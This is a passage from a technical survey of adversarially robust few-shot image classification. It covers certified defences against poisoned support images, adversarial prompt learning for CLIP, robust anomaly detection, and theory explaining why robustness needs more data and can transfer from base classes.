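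The trimming may also help with honest mistakes, such as a mislabelled photograph or one that shows mostly background. Wang, Zou and Jia suggest this for support images that differ strongly from the rest of their class. Trimming can do little about the worst sets found by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the search chose every image. Reviewers of the FCert paper doubted that an opponent could often tamper with so few images in practice. Their objection is strong when the operator took the photographs, but much weaker when they came from the internet.

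### Using the name of the class as well

LeFCert, the method of *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, adds a source of information that tampering with photographs cannot reach. It uses CLIP, a large model that places pictures and written descriptions in the same feature space, so that a photograph of a truck lies near a phrase such as "a photo of a truck". Its score for each class is

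R = P + λ × Q × d(query, name)

where P is the sum of the trimmed distances from the query to the support images, Q is the trimmed average distance from the support images to the name, d(query, name) is the distance from the query to the name, and λ sets how much the name counts. The smallest score wins. The support images influence both P and Q, so LeFCert trims both. Shifting the sorted lists by T places, as in FCert, then gives the guarantee.

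The stated aim is to rely more on the class name when the support images agree with it, but in the final formula the name's weight increases with Q, so the name counts for more when the images disagree with it. The tests still show a large benefit from adding the name. They used ten images per class and counted bad images across all five classes together, which is easier than tolerating the same number in each class. Certified accuracy is the share of queries that the system classifies correctly and can guarantee.

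| Collection | Method | No bad images | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CUB | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so one query changes it by two percentage points. A separate test with 500 queries from one CIFAR-FS task gave similar results. With four bad images, the most that a class of ten can tolerate, FCert guaranteed 37% of queries and LeFCert 90%. With five, both fall to zero, even though LeFCert also uses the class name, because the opponent could place all five in one class and control half of it.

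The name may not help much with a rare vehicle. CIFAR-FS consists of everyday things that appear in many captions, while a prototype's designation may appear rarely or never in CLIP's training data. If CLIP embeds the name far from the vehicle's photographs, the extra term could mislead the classifier.

The calculation above assumes that the opponent can choose different bad images for every query, but in practice all queries share the same support set. A variant, LeFCert-C, searches for the single division of bad images among the classes that would leave the most queries without a guarantee. On TieredImageNet with four bad images, this raised the guaranteed share from 71% to 85% without changing the classifier.

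Another variant, LeFCert-LD, goes past the halfway limit by assuming that the opponent can alter the images only slightly. It makes many noisy copies of each image, uses a second model to remove most of the noise, and averages the copies' features, so a small change to the image can shift the average only slightly. With seven bad images out of the 50 in a TieredImageNet task, it could still guarantee 48% of queries. But the permitted change is tiny, with a total length of 0.1, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. LeFCert-LD also took about an hour to process ten episodes, compared with five seconds for plain LeFCert.

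FCert and LeFCert both assume that nobody has tampered with the extractor or the queries, whereas adversarial querying allows for tampered queries. Wang, Zou and Jia propose combining FCert with a certified defence for queries, but leave that to later work.

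## Adapting large pretrained models with a few images

CLIP, the image-and-text model that LeFCert uses, can classify a photograph without labelled images by comparing it with written class names. An operator with five photographs of a vehicle could therefore start from CLIP and adjust it with those photographs, instead of training a feature extractor on base classes.

### Matching an image to a name

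CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on about 400 million images with captions. Training pulled the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the operator puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a ...". If v is the photograph's feature vector and tᵢ that of the description of class i, the probability of class i is

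p(i | x) = exp( cos(v, tᵢ)/τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(v, tⱼ)/τ )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a small constant. With τ at 0.01, a photograph with a cosine of 0.30 to one name and 0.25 to another favours the first by e⁵, or about 148 to 1. An attacker who shifts the cosines by a few hundredths can therefore reverse a confident answer.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, attacked CLIP on 11 image collections, ranging from EuroSAT, with satellite photographs of ten kinds of land cover, to ImageNet, with 1,000 kinds of object. On average, CLIP classified 61.91% of unaltered images correctly but only 4.26% under 100-step PGD, even with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size. On photographs of 196 car models, accuracy fell from 60.40% to 0.30%.

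### Learning a prompt from attacked images

Retraining all of CLIP on a few images would risk overfitting, as it does with smaller networks. Prompt learning keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a prompt, which is a few extra vectors added to the model's inputs. The text encoder receives a description as a series of vectors, roughly one per word, and the image encoder receives an image as a series of vectors, one per square patch. Training can give the prompt vectors any values, so they need not correspond to real words or patches.

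FAP, Zhou and colleagues' method, inserts two such vectors into each encoder at each of the first nine layers. It computes the text prompts from the image prompts with linear maps and trains only the image prompts and these maps, about 0.42 million parameters in all. Training repeats four steps.

1. Encode a batch of labelled images and all the class names, using the current prompts.
2. Run two steps of PGD on each image, within 1/255, to move its class probabilities as far as possible from those of the clean image.
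3. Encode the altered images with the same prompts.
4. Compute the loss and adjust the prompts to lower it.

The loss for an image x with label y and altered version x′ is

L = CE( p(x), y ) + λ [ cos(v, v′) + 1 ] KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, v and v′ are the image features before and after the attack, and λ is 1.5. Without the term in square brackets, this would be the TRADES loss. That term equals 2 when the attack leaves the direction of the image features unchanged and 0 when it reverses that direction, so the penalty gets the most weight when the attack has barely changed the direction.

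Most robust training does the opposite and keeps an attacked image's features close to the clean ones. Zhou and colleagues added the bracket because, without it, some attacked images had almost the same features as clean ones. They concluded that training was lowering the loss by weakening the attacks it generated. With the bracket, an attacked image's features can move away from the clean ones as long as the match to the class names stays the same.

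The bracket's measured benefit is small. With 16 images per class, it raised average robust accuracy from 37.70% to 39.15%, but repeated runs of FAP varied by about two points. Replacing the KL term with cross-entropy on the attacked images had a larger effect, lowering robust accuracy to 26.57%.

### Accuracy from one to 16 images

The table gives FAP's accuracy, in per cent, on clean images and under 100-step PGD at 1/255. The attacker knows both the learned prompts and CLIP's public weights. Random guessing would score 0.5% on the 196 car models, 1% on the 100 aircraft variants and 10% on the satellite images.

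| Labelled images per class | Average of 11 collections | Cars | Aircraft | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned CLIP) | 61.91 / 4.26 | 60.40 / 0.30 | 19.20 / 0.00 | 45.20 / 0.03 |
| 1 | 35.42 / 7.88 | 34.70 / 4.83 | 2.37 / 0.07 | 31.37 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 48.17 / 14.05 | 38.60 / 7.27 | 9.57 / 1.10 | 43.80 / 1.00 |
| 4 | 53.38 / 19.59 | 43.20 / 11.17 | 19.57 / 3.93 | 64.37 / 3.60 |
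| 8 | 62.17 / 29.51 | 48.47 / 15.10 | 21.03 / 6.07 | 76.57 / 29.30 |
| 16 | 65.32 / 34.61 | 54.23 / 19.23 | 23.50 / 7.97 | 81.70 / 39.73 |

With one image per class, tuning lowers clean accuracy by over 26 points and raises robustness by less than four. Matching CLIP's zero-shot clean accuracy takes eight images per class, and on cars even 16 are not enough.

The result also depends heavily on which images the operator has. On a dataset of pet breeds, clean accuracy with one image per class averaged 49.23% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.72 points. Average accuracy was lower with four images per class (42.10%) than with two (64.23%).

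An older method, AdvVP, learns only image prompts and keeps the handwritten descriptions. With one image per class, its average robust accuracy was 14.04%, higher than FAP's, but it was no better with 16. Part of its one-shot score looks like guessing, because on the satellite images it scored 9.87% clean and 9.80% under attack, about what a classifier would score by giving every image the same answer.

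FAP's main advantage over AdvVP is that it needs much less data. Zhou and colleagues tuned it on 16 images of each ImageNet class, which took 0.71 days on one graphics card, and then tested it on the other ten collections. Its average robust accuracy was 25.06%. AdvVP reached 25.21% in the same test after training on all of ImageNet for 49.9 days.

PGD overestimates robustness in these tests. FAP tuned on ImageNet averaged 24.23% robust accuracy across all 11 datasets under PGD, but 17.41% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

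### More varied practice attacks

*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ER-APT, which changes how training searches for adversarial examples. PGD follows a single path from one starting point and may miss more damaging alterations nearby. ER-APT works with nine altered versions of each image. In each round, it takes a gradient step on all nine and keeps the three with the highest loss. It replaces the other six with three made by adding small random changes to the kept versions and three made by blending pairs of them. After the last round, it trains the prompts on the three most damaging versions.

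ER-APT also adjusts the weights of the clean and robust loss terms after each epoch. It divides each term's loss by its value an epoch earlier and gives more weight to the term whose loss is falling more slowly. If the clean loss fell by a fifth and the robust loss did not change, the clean weight would go from 1.0 to about 0.90 and the robust weight from 1.5 to about 1.65.

In the main test, the experimenters split each collection into tuned classes, with 16 labelled images each, and new classes, with none, which CLIP must recognise from their names alone. A vehicle with a few photographs is like a tuned class with fewer images. At a budget of 1/255, ER-APT averaged 41.81% robust accuracy on the tuned classes and 26.29% on the new ones over the 11 collections, compared with 38.05% and 21.86% for FAP. ER-APT took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long to train.

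ER-APT's lead over FAP in robust accuracy shrank to 1.61 points when every class had 16 images. More varied attacks therefore seem to help most when the model is given class names but no images.

### Starting from a robust encoder

FAP uses ordinary CLIP, and Zhou and colleagues describe no adversarial pretraining of its image encoder. All the robustness must therefore come from the prompts, which can provide it only by changing the image features. When Zhou and colleagues trained only text prompts, which don't affect those features, average robust accuracy with 16 images per class was 6.42%, compared with 34.61% for FAP. Earlier results with frozen extractors support the same conclusion.

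ADAPT, the method in *Learning What Not to Learn*, instead starts from TeCoA, a version of CLIP already adversarially trained on a large, general image collection. The paper's August 2026 tests also apply FAP to this encoder. The table compares the two starting points on the split into tuned and new classes, with 16 images per tuned class and a budget of 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over 11 collections.

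| Encoder and prompts | Tuned classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, FAP | 70.52 / 38.05 | 49.58 / 21.86 |
| Ordinary CLIP, ER-APT | 71.76 / 41.81 | 53.88 / 26.29 |
| TeCoA, handwritten descriptions | 54.38 / 40.07 | 55.57 / 41.64 |
| TeCoA, FAP | 72.36 / 57.27 | 56.62 / 43.34 |
| TeCoA, ADAPT | 72.18 / 56.56 | 61.21 / 45.89 |

Changing the encoder raised FAP's robust accuracy by 19 points on the tuned classes and 21 on the new ones. The two sets of experiments used slightly different attacks during training, but that could hardly explain gains this large. TeCoA with handwritten descriptions and no labelled images was more robust than FAP using ordinary CLIP and 16 images per class. On the new classes, nearly all the robustness came from the encoder, and prompt learning added two to four points.

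As with smaller networks, the robustness has to come from adversarial training on plentiful data. An operator who tunes ordinary CLIP on a few photographs relies on those photographs for both robustness and knowledge of the new class.

### ADAPT and its combined score

As prompt training continues, the loss on attacked images stays level or falls for the tuned classes but rises for new ones. *Learning What Not to Learn* attributes this to shortcuts, which are patterns that help the prompt withstand attacks on the tuned classes but are useless for others. ADAPT addresses the problem by training decoy prompts to absorb the shortcuts and keeping the target prompt, the one it will actually use, from learning them. Each round has three steps.

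1. Run PGD on the images against the target prompt.
2. Pick a decoy at random. Train it to classify the attacked images while moving its text features away from those of the handwritten descriptions.
3. Train the target prompt to classify the same images. Its loss is CE + 30 ‖t − h‖₁ + 0.05 cos²(t̄, d̄), where t is its text features and h those of the handwritten descriptions. The averages over all classes for the target and decoy are t̄ and d̄.

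The middle term keeps the target close to the handwritten descriptions. The last term, which is zero when the target and decoy are at right angles, keeps the target from relying on the direction the decoy learned. ADAPT discards the decoys after training, so they add no computation when it classifies an image.

The middle term, which keeps the prompts close to the handwritten descriptions, matters most. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, a version of ADAPT with only text prompts had 15.65% robust accuracy on new classes. This fell to 12.54% without the middle term and 13.16% without the last term.

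For tests in which every class has a few images, *Learning What Not to Learn* combines clean accuracy A and robust accuracy R into a single score, their harmonic mean:

H = 2AR / (A + R)

H stays closer to the lower of clean and robust accuracy, so high clean accuracy cannot hide poor robustness. The table gives H at 4/255, averaged over the 11 collections, for the version of ADAPT that learns both image and text prompts. All three rows use the TeCoA encoder, which scores 16.34% with handwritten descriptions and no labelled images.

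| Method | 1-shot | 4-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts only, without decoys | 17.40 | 21.91 | 29.02 |
| FAP | 19.55 | 22.77 | 28.39 |
| ADAPT | 19.96 | 24.78 | 30.11 |

ADAPT has the highest score in every column, but with one image it beats FAP by only 0.41 points. ADAPT's one-image score combines 38.06% clean accuracy with 13.53% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy rises to about 17% with four images and 21% with 16.

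The car dataset is harder than average. With one image of each car model, ADAPT's clean accuracy was 26.90% and its robust accuracy was 3.52%; with four images, they were 34.05% and 5.32%; and with 16, they were 38.68% and 7.18%. The robust accuracies are well above the 0.5% expected from guessing, but even with 16 images of each car model, ADAPT still misclassified more than nine in ten images under attack.

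ADAPT was also tested against stronger attacks than PGD. On the new classes of ten datasets, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 16.45% to 13.79%. Another attack, which used the decoys to choose which wrong answers to target, lowered the text-only version's robust accuracy on tuned classes from 27.48% to 23.62%. PGD therefore overstated ADAPT's robustness, but most of it remained under the stronger attacks.

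Changing the encoder again made more difference than changing the prompt method. On the same ten collections, a larger version of TeCoA raised ADAPT's robust accuracy on new classes from 16.45% to 40.83%, while ADAPT's lead over FAP on the smaller encoder was about 1.5 points.

### Why these are not 5-way scores

None of these figures is directly comparable with a 5-way score at 8/255. FAP and ER-APT used a budget of 1/255 for their main results, and ADAPT used 1/255 and 4/255. When Zhou and colleagues raised the training and testing budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, FAP's average under the two AutoAttack attacks fell from 17.41% to 10.23%.

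Having more classes has the opposite effect and lowers scores. With every class included, the model chooses among ten to 1,000 answers instead of five, and even splitting ImageNet in half leaves 500 classes in each part. A robust accuracy of 20% is therefore well above chance in a 196-way task, though it is no better than guessing in a 5-way task.

CLIP's pretraining data may also include many captioned pictures of the test classes, such as pet breeds or popular cars. In a standard few-shot episode, by contrast, the network has not been trained on the novel classes. "One-shot" for CLIP therefore counts only the labelled images that the operator supplies, not any pictures of the class used in pretraining.

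### A defence without class names

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) used the full budget of 8/255, but for the different task of spotting defects in manufactured objects. Their detector uses DINOv2, a large pretrained image-only model, with fixed weights.

The operator supplies one to eight pictures of normal objects, and DINOv2 turns each small patch in them into a feature vector. For a new picture, the detector measures the distance from each patch to the most similar normal patch. It then averages the largest 1% of these distances, and a high average suggests a defect.

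PGD works badly on this detector because the closest normal patch keeps changing during the attack, which makes the gradient erratic. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distances, using 50 more normal images, and ran PGD through that network.

Their defence has two parts. The first scores the original picture and seven copies shifted by up to seven pixels in each direction, then takes the median score for each patch. Shifting the picture misaligns the attacker's changes with the 14-pixel patches. The second is a purifier like that of Dong, Wang and colleagues, trained here on noisy and attacked copies of the support images. Because those attacks are made with the distance-predicting network, the defence benefits indirectly from the 50 extra pictures and is not strictly few-shot.

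The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for three collections of industrial images. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random defective object higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%. Each cell shows AUROC under a 20-step PGD attack, first without the defence and then with it.

| Collection | 1-shot | 2-shot | 4-shot | 8-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 20.8 / 65.1 | 23.9 / 72.9 | 25.8 / 76.2 | 23.5 / 82.6 |
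| VisA | 21.2 / 51.6 | 22.6 / 57.4 | 24.9 / 61.8 | 24.4 / 62.0 |
| MPDD | 30.1 / 52.1 | 32.6 / 52.5 | 32.1 / 59.4 | 34.1 / 60.8 |

Undefended scores are far below 50% because the attack makes defective objects look more normal than defect-free ones. The defence reverses this and lowers the score on unaltered pictures by at most 3.5 points. With one picture on VisA or MPDD, though, the defended detector is barely better than guessing.

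An attacker who knows about the defence can do more damage, so scores under this kind of attack are safer to rely on. Khan and Krawczyk ran such an attack through the shifts and the purifier together, with four support images. It lowered the MVTec-AD score from 76.2% to 67.1% and the MPDD score from 59.4% to 55.4%, while the VisA score stayed at about 62%.

Adversarial training on support images did little for the classifiers described earlier, so the result for a purifier trained mainly on such images is more encouraging. However, the detector only has to decide whether an object looks unusual, rather than tell five similar vehicles apart, and an AUROC of 67% cannot be converted into a classification accuracy.

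### Radar images and obscure names

CLIP learned mostly from ordinary captioned pictures, and the 11 collections contain no radar images. A radar image shows a vehicle as bright reflections and shadow, so features learned from photographs may work poorly on radar images. The closest evidence comes from EuroSAT, which shows land from above but not individual vehicles.

Robustness learned on ordinary photographs did not carry over to EuroSAT. FAP tuned on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 15.30% on the satellite images, compared with 45.20% for untuned CLIP. Even at 1/255, its robust accuracy was 9.97%, about the same as guessing. TeCoA did little better at 4/255, with 11.22%.

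Labelled satellite images made FAP much more robust, but only when there were enough of them. With 16 per class, FAP reached 81.70% clean accuracy and 39.73% robust accuracy, so CLIP's features were usable for an unfamiliar kind of image. With four per class, clean accuracy was 64.37% but robust accuracy was only 3.60%. A system tuned on a few radar images might likewise do well in ordinary tests and fail under attack.

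The text encoder is much less useful when a class has an obscure name. Many classes in the aircraft collection have names such as "737-800", and untuned CLIP identified only 19.20% of the aircraft images, compared with 60.40% for cars. The names are probably not the only cause, because aircraft variants also look very similar. But 16 labelled images per variant raised clean accuracy by only about four points.

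ADAPT could be especially sensitive to a bad name, because its most useful term keeps the prompt close to the handwritten description. If CLIP has never learned what a designation refers to, that term would keep the prompt close to text that doesn't represent the vehicle. The operator could instead describe the vehicle in common words, such as "an eight-wheeled armoured truck", though two similar vehicles might then share a description. A model like DINOv2 needs no name, but it has to learn everything about the new vehicle from the few images.

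## Why robustness can carry over to new classes

Networks trained on attacked images of the base classes keep some robustness on new classes, even though they adapt to those classes using a few clean images. Theory suggests why a few images are rarely enough for robustness on their own, and why training on other classes can make up for the shortage. The proofs are for models much simpler than image networks, so they show how the effect can arise but not how large it will be.

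### Robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An example is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + noise

The two classes are centred at θ and −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1.

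If σ is at most a constant times the fourth root of d, a single labelled example is very likely to give a classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered queries. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε. For a fixed ε that is not too small, the number of examples n needed for robust accuracy then lies between two limits:

c ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. The upper limit comes from a classifier that simply averages its examples. The lower limit applies when the noise is as large as one-example learning allows, and it holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has. With fewer examples, the expected robust error is almost one half, which a classifier could match by giving the same answer every time.

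In the proof of the lower limit, the attacker has the same examples as the learner. The attacker uses them to compute the best estimate of θ, then subtracts it from queries of class +1 and adds it to queries of class −1. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only those examples. When examples are few and noisy, the best estimate is close to zero in every coordinate, so the attacker can make these changes within the perturbation budget. More examples bring the estimate closer to θ, until the changes exceed the budget.

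### The Gaussian model in numbers

Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, with class means of +1 and −1 in each, noise of standard deviation 5 and a budget of 0.5. The learner does not assume that the means are the same in every coordinate. It takes k labelled examples in all, reverses the signs of those from class −1, and averages them to get one weight per coordinate. To classify a query, it multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the results, and chooses class +1 if this score is positive. A 2-way 5-shot task has k = 10.

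Each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5/√k. For a clean query from class +1, the score averages about 10,000 whatever the value of k. Noise in the query makes the score vary, with a standard deviation of

5 × √(10,000 × (1 + 25/k))

At k = 1 this is about 2,550, so the average score is 3.9 standard deviations above zero and the classifier gets more than 99.99% of clean queries right.

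As in the earlier pixel example, the attacker can lower the score by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. At k = 1, the noise in each weight is five times as large as the signal, so about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. The average absolute value across all 10,000 weights is 4.07. The attack therefore lowers the score by 0.5 × 10,000 × 4.07, or about 20,340, from 10,000 to −10,340. This is 4.1 standard deviations below zero, so almost every attacked query is misclassified.

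Errors in the weights do little harm on clean queries because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. An attacker prevents this by choosing the direction of the change separately in each coordinate, so a large weight helps the attacker even if it is pure noise.

| Examples in all (k) | Average size of a weight | Score lost to the attack | Average score left | Standard deviation | Robust accuracy |
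|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 20,340 | −10,340 | 2,550 | below 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.44 | 12,200 | −2,200 | 1,530 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 9,800 | 200 | 1,220 | 56% |
| 7 | 1.71 | 8,570 | 1,430 | 1,070 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 7,530 | 2,470 | 940 | 99.6% |

Clean accuracy is above 99.99% in every row, while robust accuracy rises from almost zero with one example to almost 100% with ten. Guessing would score 50%. With unlimited examples, every weight would be 1, and the score under attack would average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The task is therefore easy to solve robustly, and the classifier fails at k = 1 only because it has too little data.

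Here, a higher dimension raises the number of examples needed for robust accuracy only if the noise also rises. With 40,000 coordinates, one example still gives excellent clean accuracy if the noise rises to about 7.1, but robust accuracy then passes 50% at ten examples instead of five. If the noise stayed at 5, robust accuracy would still pass 50% at five examples.

This is a toy model, and its figures do not predict results for photographs, whose pixels are neither independent nor Gaussian. The calculation shows only that averaging fails with one example, not that every method would. For the same dimension, noise and budget, the exact lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues gives an unavoidable error of practically zero at k = 1.

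The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model, in which every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds its inputs can be robust after one example. A similar step reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

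Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also suggest that robust training is short of data in practice. An adversarially trained network classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but got only 47% of attacked test images right. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

### How shared features reduce the need

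Now suppose the learner in this example already knows, from training on the base classes, that the 10,000 coordinates form 100 blocks of 100 and that each class has the same mean throughout a block. It then has to estimate 100 numbers for a new task instead of 10,000.

Averaging the coordinates within each block of a single example reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 0.5. Only about 2% of the weights now have the wrong sign, and their average size is 1.01. The attack lowers the score by about 5,040 and leaves 4,960, with a standard deviation of 560. Robust accuracy with one example rises from almost 0% to almost 100%, although the attacker has the same budget and can still change every coordinate.

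However, the blocks help only because the attacker cannot move a block's average past the midpoint between the classes. The class means are 2 apart in each block, and the attack shifts the average by at most 0.5. If the means were +0.4 and −0.4, the attacker could move each class past the midpoint, and no number of examples would make the classifier robust. The base classes must therefore supply features that are few and hard for an attacker to change.

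Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, proved how much a small number of shared features can help with clean data. Their learner has T source tasks with n₁ examples each, and a new task with n₂ examples. The correct answers in every task depend on the same m features, each a weighted sum of the d inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error on the new task compared with the best possible predictor is at most

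md/(n₁T) + m/n₂

Learning the new task alone would give an error of d/n₂. With 10,000 input dimensions and 100 shared features, the part of the error that depends on the new examples is a hundred times smaller. The other part comes from learning the features, and all n₁T source examples help reduce it.

The source tasks have to be varied enough to reveal every shared feature. The theorem requires at least twice as many tasks as features, which is hard to meet when there are few base vehicle classes. The source inputs must also vary in every direction in which the new inputs vary. If all the source images showed vehicles from the side, for instance, they might reveal little about the features needed to recognise one from above. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about variety and defines task diversity in a way that also covers deep neural networks.

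The new task still needs more examples than there are shared features. A 5-way 5-shot episode has 25 labelled images, whereas the MetaOptNet that Agarwal and colleagues examined produces 2,560 features. Du and colleagues also proved a version for large numbers of features, in which the number of examples needed depends on how many features contribute substantially. That version is closer to a real network but, like the first, it concerns predicting numbers from unaltered inputs.

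### What adversarial training does to the features

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, asked when attacks during source training improve the shared features. Their model generalises the block example. Each task has two classes with opposite centres, and the centres of all tasks are combinations of a few shared directions. The learner finds the best linear classifier for each source task under attack, then extracts the directions these classifiers share. It fits the new task on clean examples, using only those directions.

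The benefit depends on how the attack is limited. If the limit applies to the total length of the change, training chooses weights β, of length at most 1, that maximize

β · μ̂ − ε‖β‖

where μ̂ is the estimated class centre and ‖β‖ is the length of β. When μ̂ is shorter than ε, the best choice is β = 0, so the task contributes nothing to the shared features. Adversarial training thus discards source tasks whose classes are hard to tell apart and learns from the clear ones. This reduces the error in the features when some tasks have a much stronger signal than others.

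When the attack is limited separately in each coordinate, as in most few-shot tests, the penalty becomes ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training then sets a weight to zero wherever the estimated mean is smaller than ε, much as the weak pixels were dropped in the earlier example. If only about s of the p coordinates matter in each task, the main error term changes from √(p/(nT)) to √(s²/(nT)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples per source task. With p = 10,000 and s = 20, the new term is one fifth the size of the old one.

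Deng and colleagues show that ordinary training already learns the features at nearly the best possible rate when all tasks have equally strong signals and no coordinates can be dropped, so adding attacks to training cannot improve on it much.

In experiments by Deng and colleagues, adversarial training on a tenth of ImageNet raised clean accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100, with only the last layer refitted. These gains seem to conflict with the large losses of clean accuracy under adversarial querying. Weaker attacks may explain part of the difference, because Deng and colleagues limited the total length of each change to 1, a small fraction of what the usual budget of 8/255 allows.

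Their theorems also bound clean error on the new task, so they explain why the features are better but not why the new classifier is robust. Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues bounded the robust error itself in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*. In their result, too, the new task's examples are needed only to fit a simple classifier on top of the shared features, which are learned from all the source examples.

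The bound assumes that features that come close to the best possible robust error on the source tasks also come close on the new one, up to a fixed factor and a small remainder. This largely assumes that robustness carries over, so the theorem is more useful for showing how few new examples are enough when it does. Watkins and colleagues also assume that the inputs of all tasks come from the same distribution and differ only in how they are labelled. Images of a vehicle that never appears in the base data would violate this. Their learner trains on attacked examples from the new task as well as the source tasks, whereas most robust few-shot methods adapt on clean images.

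### Robust adaptation from clean examples

Two studies of transformers come closer to the few-shot setting. A transformer is a network that processes a list of items and can use each item to interpret the others. In in-context learning, the operator supplies the labelled examples and the query as one list, and the network predicts the query's label without changing its weights. In both studies, pretraining covers many tasks, with clean examples and attacked queries, so the objective has the same form as adversarial querying.

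Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, analysed a one-layer transformer. In each pretraining task, one strong coordinate always equals the label, and the others are weakly related to it, with values between zero and λ times the label. The strong coordinate differs from task to task. With 20 coordinates and λ = 0.1, if a classifier weights all the coordinates equally, changing each one by about 0.1 is enough to reduce its average margin to zero. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate withstands any change smaller than 1, but it fails on tasks where another coordinate is the strong one.

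The adversarially pretrained transformer avoids this problem by using the examples to find which coordinates are strong in the new task. Kumano and colleagues proved this for a fairly wide range of new tasks, provided weak features don't vastly outnumber strong ones. But they bounded only the average margin, so the model could still give many wrong answers.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a stronger result about accuracy. Each task again has two Gaussian classes with opposite centres, but the noise may differ between directions. A new task is a randomly rotated copy of the same pair of classes, and the attacker can make any change up to a fixed total length. For a direction in which the class mean is μᵢ and the noise has variance vᵢ, the most robust classifier uses the weight

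wᵢ = μᵢ / (vᵢ + τ)

This form assumes the noise in different directions is independent. The number τ is zero when there is no attack and rises with the attack budget.

A case with two directions shows what τ does. Suppose the first has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 20, so the classifier relies mostly on the second direction, where the classes differ by a small but very consistent amount. Against changes with a total length of 0.54, τ is 1 and the best weights are 0.50 and 0.20.

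| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (1 and 20) | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Best under attack (0.50 and 0.20) | 86.0% | 69.2% |

No classifier could exceed 69.2% accuracy under this attack, even with full knowledge of both classes. A classifier that is as robust as possible must therefore lose nearly 13 points of clean accuracy.

Kumano proved that a sufficiently deep linear transformer, one with a simplified form of attention, can apply the most robust weights to a new task after adversarial pretraining. It needs at most one layer for each distinct noise level among the directions that separate the classes. With T pretraining tasks and N clean examples per task, its robust error exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

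1/√T + 1/N

Pretraining on more tasks reduces the first term, and more examples of the new task reduce the second. Once pretraining has used enough tasks, the excess error is of order 1/N.

Ordinary pretraining instead produces the weights for τ = 0, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Its robust error stays above the best possible by a fixed amount whenever the directions that separate the classes differ in noise level. If they all have the same noise level, τ shrinks every weight in the same proportion and leaves the decisions unchanged, so ordinary pretraining does just as well. The advantage of adversarial pretraining comes from directions that are reliable on clean data but easy to attack.

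Even this transformer needs more examples for robust prediction than for clean prediction. Kumano considered attacks that almost cancel the difference between the classes. In high dimensions, clean prediction needs only one example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number that grows in proportion to √d to come within the same distance. Pretraining determines how cautious the network is, but the network must still infer from the examples how the new task has been rotated.

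A simulation with 100 dimensions and 1,000 pretraining tasks shows the effect of having few examples. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Examples in all (N) | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 / 63.5 | 84.8 / 67.8 |
| 50 | 95.1 / 52.8 | 92.4 / 75.5 |
| 100 | 98.0 / 45.1 | 93.6 / 76.6 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 / 45.1 | 94.0 / 77.6 |

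With ten examples, or about five per class, adversarial pretraining adds only 4.3 points of robust accuracy, about as much as the ordinary model varies between runs. With 100 examples, it adds over 31 points. More examples make the ordinary model less robust, probably because it gets better at finding the directions that are easy to attack.

### Tasks outside the training family

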